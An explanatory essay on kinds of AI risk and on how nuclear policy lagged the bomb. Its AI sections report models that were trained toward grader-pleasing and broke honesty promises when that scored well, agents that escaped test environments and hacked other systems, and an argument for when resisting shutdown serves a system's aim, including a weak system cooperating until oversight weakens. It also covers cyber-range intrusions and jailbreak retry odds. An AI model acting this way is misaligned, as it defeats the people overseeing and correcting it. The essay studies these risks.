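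Each danger requires different preparation. Strong network defences would help against both criminals and a system that is out of control, but would do less to calm two frightened governments. Refusing to sell the system to criminals would do nothing about the other two dangers. The joint centre seems to have recognised early that it matters to distinguish these dangers, since one of the two workshops Kumar lists under the grant was about classifying risks.

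### What the 2018 report on misuse predicted

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was the first comprehensive treatment of misuse. Its 26 authors, including Dafoe and Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote it after a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. They considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or was plausible within five years, and they deliberately left out races between developers.

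Their central argument is that AI lowers the cost of effective attacks. Attackers usually have to choose between quality and quantity. A criminal can send a million people the same crude email asking for a password, or research one victim and write a message that seems to come from a friend. The tailored message works far better but takes skilled labour. If attackers have an AI system that writes tailored messages cheaply and that they can copy at will, they no longer have to choose.

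The same reasoning applies to break-ins. An attack pays when p × v > c, where p is the chance of success, v is what the target is worth to the attacker and c is the cost of trying. If an expert charges $50,000 and succeeds half the time, only targets worth more than $100,000 are worth attacking. If the cost falls to $500, anything worth more than $1,000 becomes a target, including small firms that nobody bothered with before. (These figures are invented, and they leave out the risk of arrest, which does not fall in the same way.)

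In 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, although 62% of respondents in a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, expected one within a year. In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency held a contest for programs that attack other systems while defending themselves, and the winner did badly when it later faced human experts. Brundage and colleagues expected such programs to improve quickly and to overtake people eventually, "though perhaps not for some time". They also forecast realistic fake video, and "deepfakes" began to spread online while they were still writing the report.

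"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" was right about the direction of AI hacking and sensibly vague about the date. Its five-year window ended in early 2023, but no AI model completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network until April 2026. Progress after that was very fast.

### Criminals, and a test on a simulated company network

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network AISI had built. AISI spent five months building it with help from a security firm. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber security, helped review the design.

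Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes Zero Energy, a range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research domains. It has many of the protections a careful firm would use, such as signed or encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The builders planted no weaknesses for the models to find. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login for its domains, and its only objective was to gain administrative control of the research systems. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

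Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold.

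The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders and responding to them. One of the stronger Windows security features was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

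The absence of defenders may matter most. In a separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on individual tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, against 51% for the older model. Irregular's staff concluded that criminals could use GPT-6 Astra to do meaningful harm to real systems, but they saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. An alert security team might therefore have caught some of the Zero Energy intrusions.

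In other ways, a real company could be easier to attack than the simulation. Zero Energy had no real users to trick and no neglected old software, both of which criminals exploit. AISI's result is strong evidence that a cheap, unaided AI attack can work on a decently protected small network, but weaker evidence that one would work on a bank with a security team on duty all night.

Developers can try to keep such abilities from criminals. OpenAI reports that in its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a criminal can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 83%. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can notice a customer who keeps trying. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky,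 which probably matters more than the refusal rate.

None of this helps once a criminal has a copy of the model and no longer needs an account. Brundage and colleagues doubted that limits on the spread of AI code could fully succeed, because some people would not comply and well-funded attackers could steal it. Defences therefore have to be ready as well, which means fixing software flaws before criminals find them and reaching small organisations that have no security staff. Work on the tests also has to start early. AISI spent five months building a test network, and the models broke into it on their first attempt. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the staff had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

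### Terrorists

Terrorists have less money and patience than organised criminals, so they gain most from an AI system that replaces skill. Serious attacks are rare partly because few people are both willing and able to commit them. If 10,000 people have the skills for a certain attack and one person in a million would want to commit it, the expected number of capable attackers is 0.01. If AI gave those skills to 100 million people, the expected number would rise to 100, even with the same share of people wanting to attack. These numbers are again invented, and the calculation assumes that lack of skill is the only obstacle.

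The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Even with perfect instructions, an attacker must still obtain materials and do delicate laboratory work, and the experts found it hard to judge how much these barriers hold novices back.

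Those practical barriers are a good place to start preparing. Brundage and colleagues note that developed countries already have reasonably effective controls on materials for explosives. Screening synthetic DNA orders would similarly restrict access to dangerous germs. These controls work whichever AI model an attacker uses, and officials can set them up without knowing when a more capable model will arrive.

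### Irresponsible governments

The applicants gave governments as their example of bad actors, and governments are the hardest to plan for. Many authoritarian governments already collect data on most of their citizens, but Brundage and colleagues point out that going through it all costs too much. AI can pick out the few video clips an officer needs to see, or analyse a network of dissidents to find its likely leaders. Robots could let a well-funded group force an unwilling population to comply. Repression has always needed many helpers, who can refuse or change sides, and a ruler with capable AI would need fewer of them.

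AISI tested the models without safeguards, which matters less when the attacker is a government. A criminal who rents a model has to get past the developer's restrictions, but a state that builds or steals one can leave them out. States can also afford far more than $168 per attempt. Zero Energy is therefore probably a better guide to what a competent government could do than to what an ordinary criminal could.

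It is less clear that AI will strengthen governments overall. Brundage and colleagues observe that social media helped security services watch people, but also helped protesters in Egypt and Ukraine reach supporters around the world. AI could also help both sides, but only if protesters had access to good models.

The 2015 applicants wanted governments to enact the centre's policies, which is a problem if governments are also the danger. In a democracy, legislators could limit how police and intelligence agencies use AI before those agencies depend on it, while courts can still enforce the limits, but a dictator would ignore such a law. Brundage and colleagues thought preventing authoritarian governments from making full use of AI would be even harder than protecting public debate in democracies, and they offered no real solution.

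### Why a very capable system might have bad aims

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence, meaning skill at finding ways to reach a goal, can vary independently of final aims. It answers a common first response to the idea of dangerous AI, which is that a really intelligent system would know better. A chess program that becomes stronger gets better at winning, but the improvement doesn't make it care whether its opponent is enjoying the game. Similarly, a system could understand human morality perfectly well, and use that understanding to predict people, without taking morality as its own aim.

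A second idea, instrumental convergence, explains why an odd aim could be dangerous as well as useless. Systems with very different final aims would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as getting more money and computing power or staying switched on. Let p be the chance that a system achieves its aim if it keeps running, and q the chance if it lets people switch it off. Let r be how much resisting would lower its chance of success, for instance because people might catch it and stop it for good. Resisting serves the aim whenever

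p − q > r

The inequality is the same whether the system aims to cure a disease or win at chess. It fails if the task is nearly finished, so that p and q are almost equal, or if accepting correction is part of the aim. It also fails when r is large, as it is for a weak system under close watch. This last case is worrying because a system could cooperate while weak and stop once it was capable enough for r to fall.

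People sometimes read more into these arguments than they establish. Orthogonality means that a brilliant system could have terrible aims, but developers do not choose aims at random. They train systems on human writing and reward them for behaving well. Instrumental convergence applies only to a system that pursues some aim consistently over time. How likely the danger is depends on what training produces, which researchers have begun to measure.

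### Evidence that training can produce the wrong aim

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's skills. The model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers hope the model learns to do what they want, but it might learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically, so developers cannot tell them apart with ordinary tests.

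Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside safety laboratory. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain behaviour while users or OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite. The other learned the reverse. If R is how often a copy shows the behaviour, the measure is

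R(grader wants it, rival does not) − R(rival wants it, grader does not)

A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. (For their main coding results the team used the log-odds of the rates, so that a behaviour already close to 0% or 100% could still register a change.)

The team needed the conflict between the two sides because, in a simpler version where the documents described only one party's wishes, models tended to assume that the others wanted the same thing. For instance, a model that had learned to please OpenAI's leaders read about a fictional European law on coding style and concluded that the leaders must support it. The team checked the new method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leaders. In a test on short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

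They applied it to versions of o3, an older OpenAI model, saved at different points in a training run without any safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
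|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was often honest, but mostly when it had learned that honesty would score well. The trend was similar in 14 coding tests of style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Sensitivity to the grader rose during training, while the balance between other pairs, such as users and leaders, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to all kinds of documents.

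The result is direct evidence that ordinary training can give a model an aim its makers did not intend, and that more of the same training can strengthen that aim. It does not show that released models behave this way, since developers add safety training before release, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Seeking a good score is also not the same as seizing resources. Højmark and colleagues cite signs of such an aim in newer models too. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, found internal traces of attention to a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, in cases where neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

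### Agents that left their test environments

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to a December 2026 Reuters article about a Bloomberg report. An agent here is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

These incidents are consistent with instrumental convergence, but they also fit a more ordinary explanation, in which engineers left a gap in the barrier and a persistent agent, told to break into things, went through it. The Zero Energy models used AISI's faulty router in much the same way, and their behaviour can be explained without hidden aims. Under either explanation, capable agents can find openings that the test's builders missed, and the damage to the outside system is the same.

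Developers therefore need secure test environments before they have the models that require them, and a way to detect bad aims before they deploy a model inside the company. OpenAI says that for GPT-6 Astra it monitors complete records of what the model does, including its written reasoning, and that the model has to pass an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend) before staff can use it. The evaluation is useful only if it can catch a model that has learned to please evaluators, and Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may score very well. Their own method avoids this problem, but it required access to partly trained versions of o3, which OpenAI does not release. A government that wanted independent checks of this kind would have to arrange that access for outsiders beforehand.

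### Harm from incentives

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) object to sorting every harm into accident or misuse. They argue that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, where a person did something bad or a machine did something unexpected. Often the important cause comes earlier, in the pressures on everyone involved. They suggest asking whether the risk would have been much lower if one person had behaved differently. If somebody else would probably have done the same thing, the problem lies in the situation. They compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the slide.

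Their best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. At first, commentators blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash a purely technical accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They had done so because they feared the car would look bad beside competitors' cars if it braked too readily, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

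A rule that every company must keep the emergency brake on during road tests would have changed the engineers' situation, because no company could have made its car look smoother by taking the risk of turning the brake off. More cautious engineers might have saved the victim without such a rule, but they would have faced the same pressure from the same boss. A better vision system would not have helped, because the existing one had worked.

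AI can also make a situation more dangerous when no one uses it carelessly and every system works as its makers intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worry that better surveillance and data analysis could let one country locate another's hidden nuclear missiles. In a crisis, the second country might then feel pressure to fire its missiles early for fear of losing them.

Structural risk has unclear boundaries, however. A court could still reasonably hold the person who turned off the brake responsible. Almost every accident has some incentive behind it, so a separate count of structural harms would include nearly every accident. The idea works better as a question to ask about any harm than as a third category of harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe intended it to complement the other two perspectives.

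Højmark and colleagues found in 2026 that a model's pull towards the grader grew during training meant to increase its capabilities, and they note that the leading laboratories are rapidly increasing this kind of training. The cause is technical, but competition makes it harder to remove because a company that cut back would risk falling behind, as in the race model. Release decisions are harder to interpret. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November that year, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week, with a "Critical" rating for cyber capability. OpenAI may have judged its safeguards good enough, and would perhaps have launched at the same time without any rivals. Outsiders can't tell whether competition affected the timing, which is a common difficulty with structural explanations.

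Preparing for structural risk takes longest because several parties have to act together. Within a country, Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the usual obstacle is that regulators lack enough money or expertise. Between countries, no higher authority governs the rivals. Governments would have to agree on what the problem is and what conduct is unacceptable, then find technical means of detecting violations and a credible way to punish them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted this work to begin in 2019, during what they called "a time of relative calm and stability", so that governments would not have to argue about procedure during an emergency.

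### When one remedy makes another danger worse

The classification matters to policymakers as well as scholars because these dangers call for different precautions, and a policy that reduces one can increase another.

| Policy | Danger it reduces | Danger it can increase |
|---|---|---|
| Let only approved users have the most capable models | Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Misuse by the governments that do the approving |
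| Publish models for anyone to download | Concentration of power | Misuse by criminals and terrorists |
| Record and inspect everything people ask a model to do | Misuse, and undetected failures of the model | State surveillance |
| Merge rival projects into one government project | Racing between companies | Misuse by that government, and racing between countries |

Restricted access is the most important of these conflicts. After Zero Energy there is a good case for keeping the full cyber abilities of such models away from the public. A government would be the natural choice to decide who gets them, but it would surely include its own agencies. Bostrom and his colleagues feared irresponsible governments, and this policy could leave a government with a powerful tool that journalists, opposition parties and private security researchers do not have. It would also hold back defenders, because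 a company trying to fix flaws needs the same skill to find them as a thief does.

Brundage and colleagues saw part of this problem in 2018. They suggested that developers might share some dangerous research only with organisations that met set criteria, such as good information security and suitable ethical standards. They also warned developers not to cite the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy that served commercial interests, and asked anyone who restricted access to give their reasons publicly. That request could also apply to a government.

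The conflict is milder if the people who grant access are not the people who use it. A licensing body could answer to a court or a legislature instead of a security ministry, and its rules could bind the police and the intelligence services as well as private firms. Security researchers outside government could have a right to apply for a licence. These arrangements would need to exist before the body issues its first licences, because an agency that already has sole access has little reason to give it up. They would not restrain a foreign government that trains its own model, so even a well-designed system of restricted access would also need agreements between states.

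## Did nuclear policy come after the bomb?

The 2015 applicants wrote that policy for earlier high-impact technologies "often followed implementation", as with nuclear fission. Whether this is true of fission depends on what counts as policy. Physicists proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority or binding agreement, then called international control, more than a year before the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Congress passed a national law on atomic energy within a year of the bombing. But the main treaty limiting which countries may have the bomb only came into force in 1970.

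### Szilard's attempts at secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933. If each nuclear reaction set off more than one further reaction, the reactions would multiply exponentially and release a huge amount of energy. He realised that this could make a bomb, and told few people. Ord recounts that Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and gave it to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret.

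The patent had almost no effect. Szilard did not know which material would sustain a chain reaction, and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea independently in 1934. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons. Szilard guessed that other physicists would now think of the chain reaction, and planned to ask Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to keep quiet about it. A bad cold delayed him, and Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all worked it out for themselves within about a week of each other.

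Szilard persuaded Fermi to hold back his fission results, but he couldn't persuade Joliot-Curie, whose team published in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April 1939. The second article showed that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. On 29 April German officials met secretly to discuss fission, and the German war office started a secret project immediately afterwards.

Szilard had more success keeping later discoveries secret. Fermi agreed not to publish a finding that graphite would work in a reactor, and in 1940 the physicist Louis Turner held back a paper on what is now called plutonium. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and relied instead on heavy water, which the Allies could sabotage. Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably helped cause this, but adds that Soviet scientists published the correct measurements and the Germans do not seem to have noticed.

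Voluntary secrecy only works if everyone who makes the discovery takes part, and in 1939 it failed because one team in Paris did not. Secrecy can also reveal the work it is meant to hide. In 1940 Soviet scientists inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb because well-known physicists had stopped publishing. Even complete secrecy would only have gained time, since Szilard had no plan yet for what governments should do with the bomb once they had it.

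### Advice to the wartime leaders

On 9 October 1941 President Roosevelt discussed "after-war control" of atomic energy "at some length" with Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research. They did nothing further, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, part of an official history of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. That autumn Roosevelt also decided that a small political committee would handle nuclear policy, and Bush then told the atomic scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. British scientists were already advising their government on it. Ord considers the American decision a large mistake because the politicians spent so little time on the subject themselves.

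Policy was still being postponed in December 1942, when Bush asked for at least $315 million to continue the project but left post-war international relations for the President to settle "at the appropriate time" (*Present Status and Future Program*, 1942).

Britain and the United States made one agreement about the bomb before it existed. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, they promised not to use it against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell anyone else about it unless both agreed. Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, hoped that a joint monopoly would keep the peace after the war.

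Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, wanted nearly the opposite. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that his written proposal had no specifics on how control would work, such as how to check for cheating, what order to do things in, or what to do with the existing plants.

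Ord believes that Bohr won Roosevelt over. If so, Roosevelt had changed his mind by September 1944, when he and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, and initialled a short note. Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) wrote in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* that the idea of informing the world, with a view to an international agreement on control, "is not accepted". ("Tube alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project.) They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. The official American edition of the note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, replaces that order with a row of dots.

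Roosevelt did not show the note to his advisers. After he died in April 1945, American officials could not find an authenticated copy, so Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for one. Bush knew only that the President had been negotiating without him. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he complained to his colleague James Conant that Roosevelt "had thought the matter only part way through".

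Bush and Conant wrote their own proposal for Stimson on 30 September. They expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb within three or four years, and thought that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race. Under their proposal, countries would exchange all scientific information freely, through an organisation with unimpeded access to every atomic laboratory, factory and military site in the world. This was a serious outline of policy, written ten months before the first test, but neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded it to Roosevelt.

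### The scientists' last attempts

In May 1945 Stimson set up an Interim Committee of senior officials to advise on using the bomb and on policy afterwards. Its members and advisers disagreed about how long the American lead would last. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years to catch up. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, wanted to push ahead and use the monopoly to make the Soviets easier to deal with.

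On 2 June the physicist Arthur Compton briefed the staff of the project's Chicago laboratory on the committee's work. The briefing set off "a flurry of activity" (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*), and nine days later seven of the scientists, including Szilard, had finished *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). It predicted that without an agreement the arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the bomb, and that other countries would take three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. It advised against a surprise attack on Japan, because nobody would then trust the United States when it proposed to abolish the weapon. It favoured demonstrating the bomb to the other Allied nations in a desert or on a barren island.

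Franck and colleagues also suggested two ways to enforce an agreement. An international board could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough to make bombs, although this would rule out nuclear power as well. Or countries could mine as much as they liked while inspectors tracked every pound, which would permit nuclear power but require more trust. They described these as preliminary suggestions for statesmen and international lawyers to study.

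Project officials were so angry about the report that they inked out some of its sentences. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on the blog Nuclear Secrecy, quotes an officer who later handled a request to declassify it and thought the request was meant to show that the scientists had recognised the political problems before the bombs fell. The scientists were right about how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb. It tested its first in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, at the end of the range that Bush, Conant and the Chicago group had given and sixteen years earlier than Groves expected.

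The last attempt came on 17 July, the day after the first test explosion. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), signed by Szilard and 69 others, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. It also warned that rival powers with uncontrolled atomic weapons would put every city in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation". The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History states in its introduction to the *Szilard Petition* that neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before Hiroshima. According to Ord, Byrnes stopped it on the way, and Groves later fired many of the signers.

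Some of the scientists' advice got through. In June the Interim Committee, urged by Oppenheimer and others, recommended telling the Soviets about the bomb, and added that Truman might suggest future talks on making it "an aid to peace". On 24 July, at the Potsdam conference, Truman mentioned to Stalin a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but did not say that it was atomic or propose any talks. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so the Americans gained little from the secrecy and lost any goodwill that honesty might have earned.

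### The plans of 1946

Within six months of Hiroshima, international control had gone from a few secret memoranda to the United Nations. In September 1945 Stimson, on his last day in office, proposed that the United States offer Moscow directly to stop work on weapons if the Soviet Union did too, and possibly to impound its existing bombs. He warned against putting the idea to a large conference, where he thought it would win "scant favor from the Soviets". The cabinet was unenthusiastic. In polls that month, some 70% of the public and over 90% of the members of Congress who replied opposed sharing atomic secrets. The Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control* describes how Truman and Byrnes chose a plan of Bush's instead, partly because it went through the UN and spared them from dealing with the Soviets directly. The UN set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January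 1946.

The Americans now needed a detailed proposal. Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and it asked five consultants to write one. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public electricity authority, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer was its physicist. They first met on 23 January and signed their report less than eight weeks later, on 16 March. It was the most detailed plan for international control produced in the United States, but according to Atomic Archive, it included ideas from Bush and Conant's 1944 memorandum.

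Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, began by trying to design an inspection system and gave up. Their main difficulty was that making fuel for a power station involves mostly the same steps as making material for a bomb. If every country ran its own plants and merely promised not to build bombs, inspectors would have to watch each stage for signs of bad faith. One type of uranium plant alone would need 300 inspectors. The work would be too dreary to attract good scientists, and local people would resent foreigners prying into their factories. Inspectors might also fail to recognise a plant that used a new method.

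The American military shared some of these doubts. A paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which the Department of State later published, held that no realistic inspection system was yet apparent, and that any country with nuclear power would need little more to build a bomb.

The consultants proposed that an Atomic Development Authority should own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. Inspection would then be much simpler, because anyone else who operated such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would do its own research to keep up with new methods, and the interesting work would attract good staff. It would spread its plants among several countries so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have a clear warning and plants of their own to use in response.

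Some of the plan's science was wrong. The plan relied partly on "denaturing", or mixing nuclear fuel with other material to make it unusable in a bomb, which Zaidi and Dafoe say is not technically possible. Barnard and colleagues also wrote that nobody would be able to maintain fusion reactions on earth in the foreseeable future. In 1952 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, which needs only a brief fusion reaction. Controlling uranium was still a good choice for people who could not be sure what the next weapon would be, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so the plan could have covered both.

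Truman then appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal at the UN. Historians disagree about how much Baruch altered it. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* mentions one major change, adding punishments that no country could veto. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that he also left more of the industry in private hands and insisted on starting with a survey of Soviet resources. The speech supports them at least on ownership. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, where the consultants had wanted outright ownership.

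Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a plan of his own. The three plans compare as follows.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report (March 1946) | Baruch Plan (14 June) | Gromyko Plan (19 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the uranium and the dangerous plants? | The international authority | The authority owns or manages the dangerous plants; private firms can mine | Each country keeps its own |
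| Inspection | A supplement to ownership | The same, with an early survey of uranium supplies | Left to a UN committee under the Security Council |
| When does the United States give up its bombs? | At a later stage, for governments to negotiate | Once the controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who punishes cheats? | Not specified | The UN, with no right of veto | National courts, and the Security Council with its veto |

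Gromyko objected to part of this reading. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, a newspaper report from that summer, records him telling a UN committee that the Soviet plan did provide for international sanctions, through the Security Council. But the Soviet Union had a veto there and could have blocked any sanctions against itself.

### Why the talks failed

Each side had written a plan that would have left the other with nearly all the risk if the plan collapsed halfway. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have shown foreigners its uranium deposits while the United States still had its bombs, factories and experts. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months while the Soviet Union carried on a secret programme that nobody had yet inspected.

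The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a Washington think tank, thinks both governments understood this. Stalin was unlikely to accept any arrangement that locked in the American advantage, even briefly, and the Soviets knew the Americans would refuse to disarm first.

It is doubtful whether either side still wanted an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating mainly for propaganda. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest, however, that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely, though they did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable.

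On 30 December 1946 the UN commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The *New York Herald Tribune*, in a report of the vote included in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, already expected Gromyko to oppose the plan in the Security Council. Token debate went on until 1948.

### How long the rules took

The next big step was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021) traces to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. The agency promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and inspects plants to check that nobody diverts material into weapons. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to IAEA inspections. The five countries that had tested a bomb by 1967 may keep their weapons, and in return they promise to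 negotiate on disarmament.

| Step | Date | Time since Hiroshima | Warheads in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Atomic Energy Commission | January 1946 | 5 months | Under 20 |
| US Atomic Energy Act | August 1946 | 1 year | Under 20 |
| First Soviet test | August 1949 | 4 years | Over 100 |
| IAEA begins | July 1957 | 12 years | About 6,000 |
| Ban on tests above ground and under water | October 1963 | 18 years | Over 30,000 |
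| Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature | July 1968 | 23 years | Nearly 40,000 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty in force | March 1970 | 24½ years | Nearly 40,000 |

Zaidi and Dafoe put the number of warheads at fewer than 20 in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959, a more than 500-fold increase, or a doubling about every 16 months. Britain, France and China had also tested bombs by the end of 1964.

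The later rules were much weaker than the plans of 1946. Baruch and Gromyko had each proposed that nobody should have atomic bombs, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty set no limit on the American and Soviet arsenals. According to a history from Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, the IAEA also relies on inspection, the method that the consultants of 1946 had thought inadequate. The consultants were probably not wrong, though, because they doubted that inspection could make rival great powers feel safe from each other, and that is not its purpose under the treaty.

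### Nuclear power stations

Safety rules for nuclear power mostly came before the power stations. A 1946 American law put all reactors under a government body, the Atomic Energy Commission, which had a committee on reactor safety by 1947. In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors with a licence. The first full-scale American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, opened in December 1957.

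Britain was slower. Calder Hall began supplying electricity in October 1956, with no independent safety regulator. A year later, a fire in a military reactor at neighbouring Windscale spread radioactive iodine over nearby farmland. Parliament did not pass a licensing law until 1959, although this was in time for the electricity industry's first nuclear stations in 1962.

The phrase "policy often followed implementation" poorly describes civil nuclear power, at least in the United States, although the early rules were not always good. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974 largely for that reason.

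### What caused the delay?

The applicants are right that binding international rules came after the bomb, but some people had thought about the problem before then. Research would have shortened the delay only if a lack of ideas was part of the cause, so the cause matters more to a research centre than the length of the delay.

Officials gave the subject almost no attention between 1941 and 1944, and nobody produced a detailed plan until 1946. If this lack of early thought had been the main cause, a small group of researchers working from 1941 might have made a large difference at very little cost. But the good ideas of 1944 went unused in Stimson's office, and when the government asked for a full plan, five people wrote one in under eight weeks. They had a great advantage over outsiders because they could visit the plants and read the secret reports.

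Secrecy did more damage. Truman became president four months before Hiroshima without knowing about the Hyde Park note. Congress did not know about it either when it passed the 1946 Act, which cut off atomic co-operation with Britain. The Act's sponsor later said he would not have proposed it had he known what Roosevelt had promised Churchill. If secrecy is the main obstacle, early research is valuable only when researchers can learn the facts and decision-makers can read the results.

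Excluding the scientists from policy also seems to have been a mistake, but it explains only part of what went wrong. Bush and Conant were as close to power as any scientists in the country, yet their proposal never reached the President. The experts had ample access in 1946, when Oppenheimer largely designed the American plan, but the plan still failed.

The conflict between the powers looks like the most important reason the talks failed. By the spring of 1946 there was a detailed plan, the public knew about the bomb and scientists were taking part, yet the powers still reached no agreement. Meanwhile Congress, which did not need Stalin's agreement, took a year to pass a law on the same technology. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough.

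Someone could reply that 1946 was already too late, and that secrecy and the surprise use of the bomb had helped to create the mistrust. Bohr and the Chicago scientists had predicted this. An open approach to Stalin in 1944 would have done little harm, since his spies were already reporting on the project. Ord makes this point but thinks it is unclear how much it would have helped. Stalin wanted his own bomb, and an open approach would probably not have changed that.

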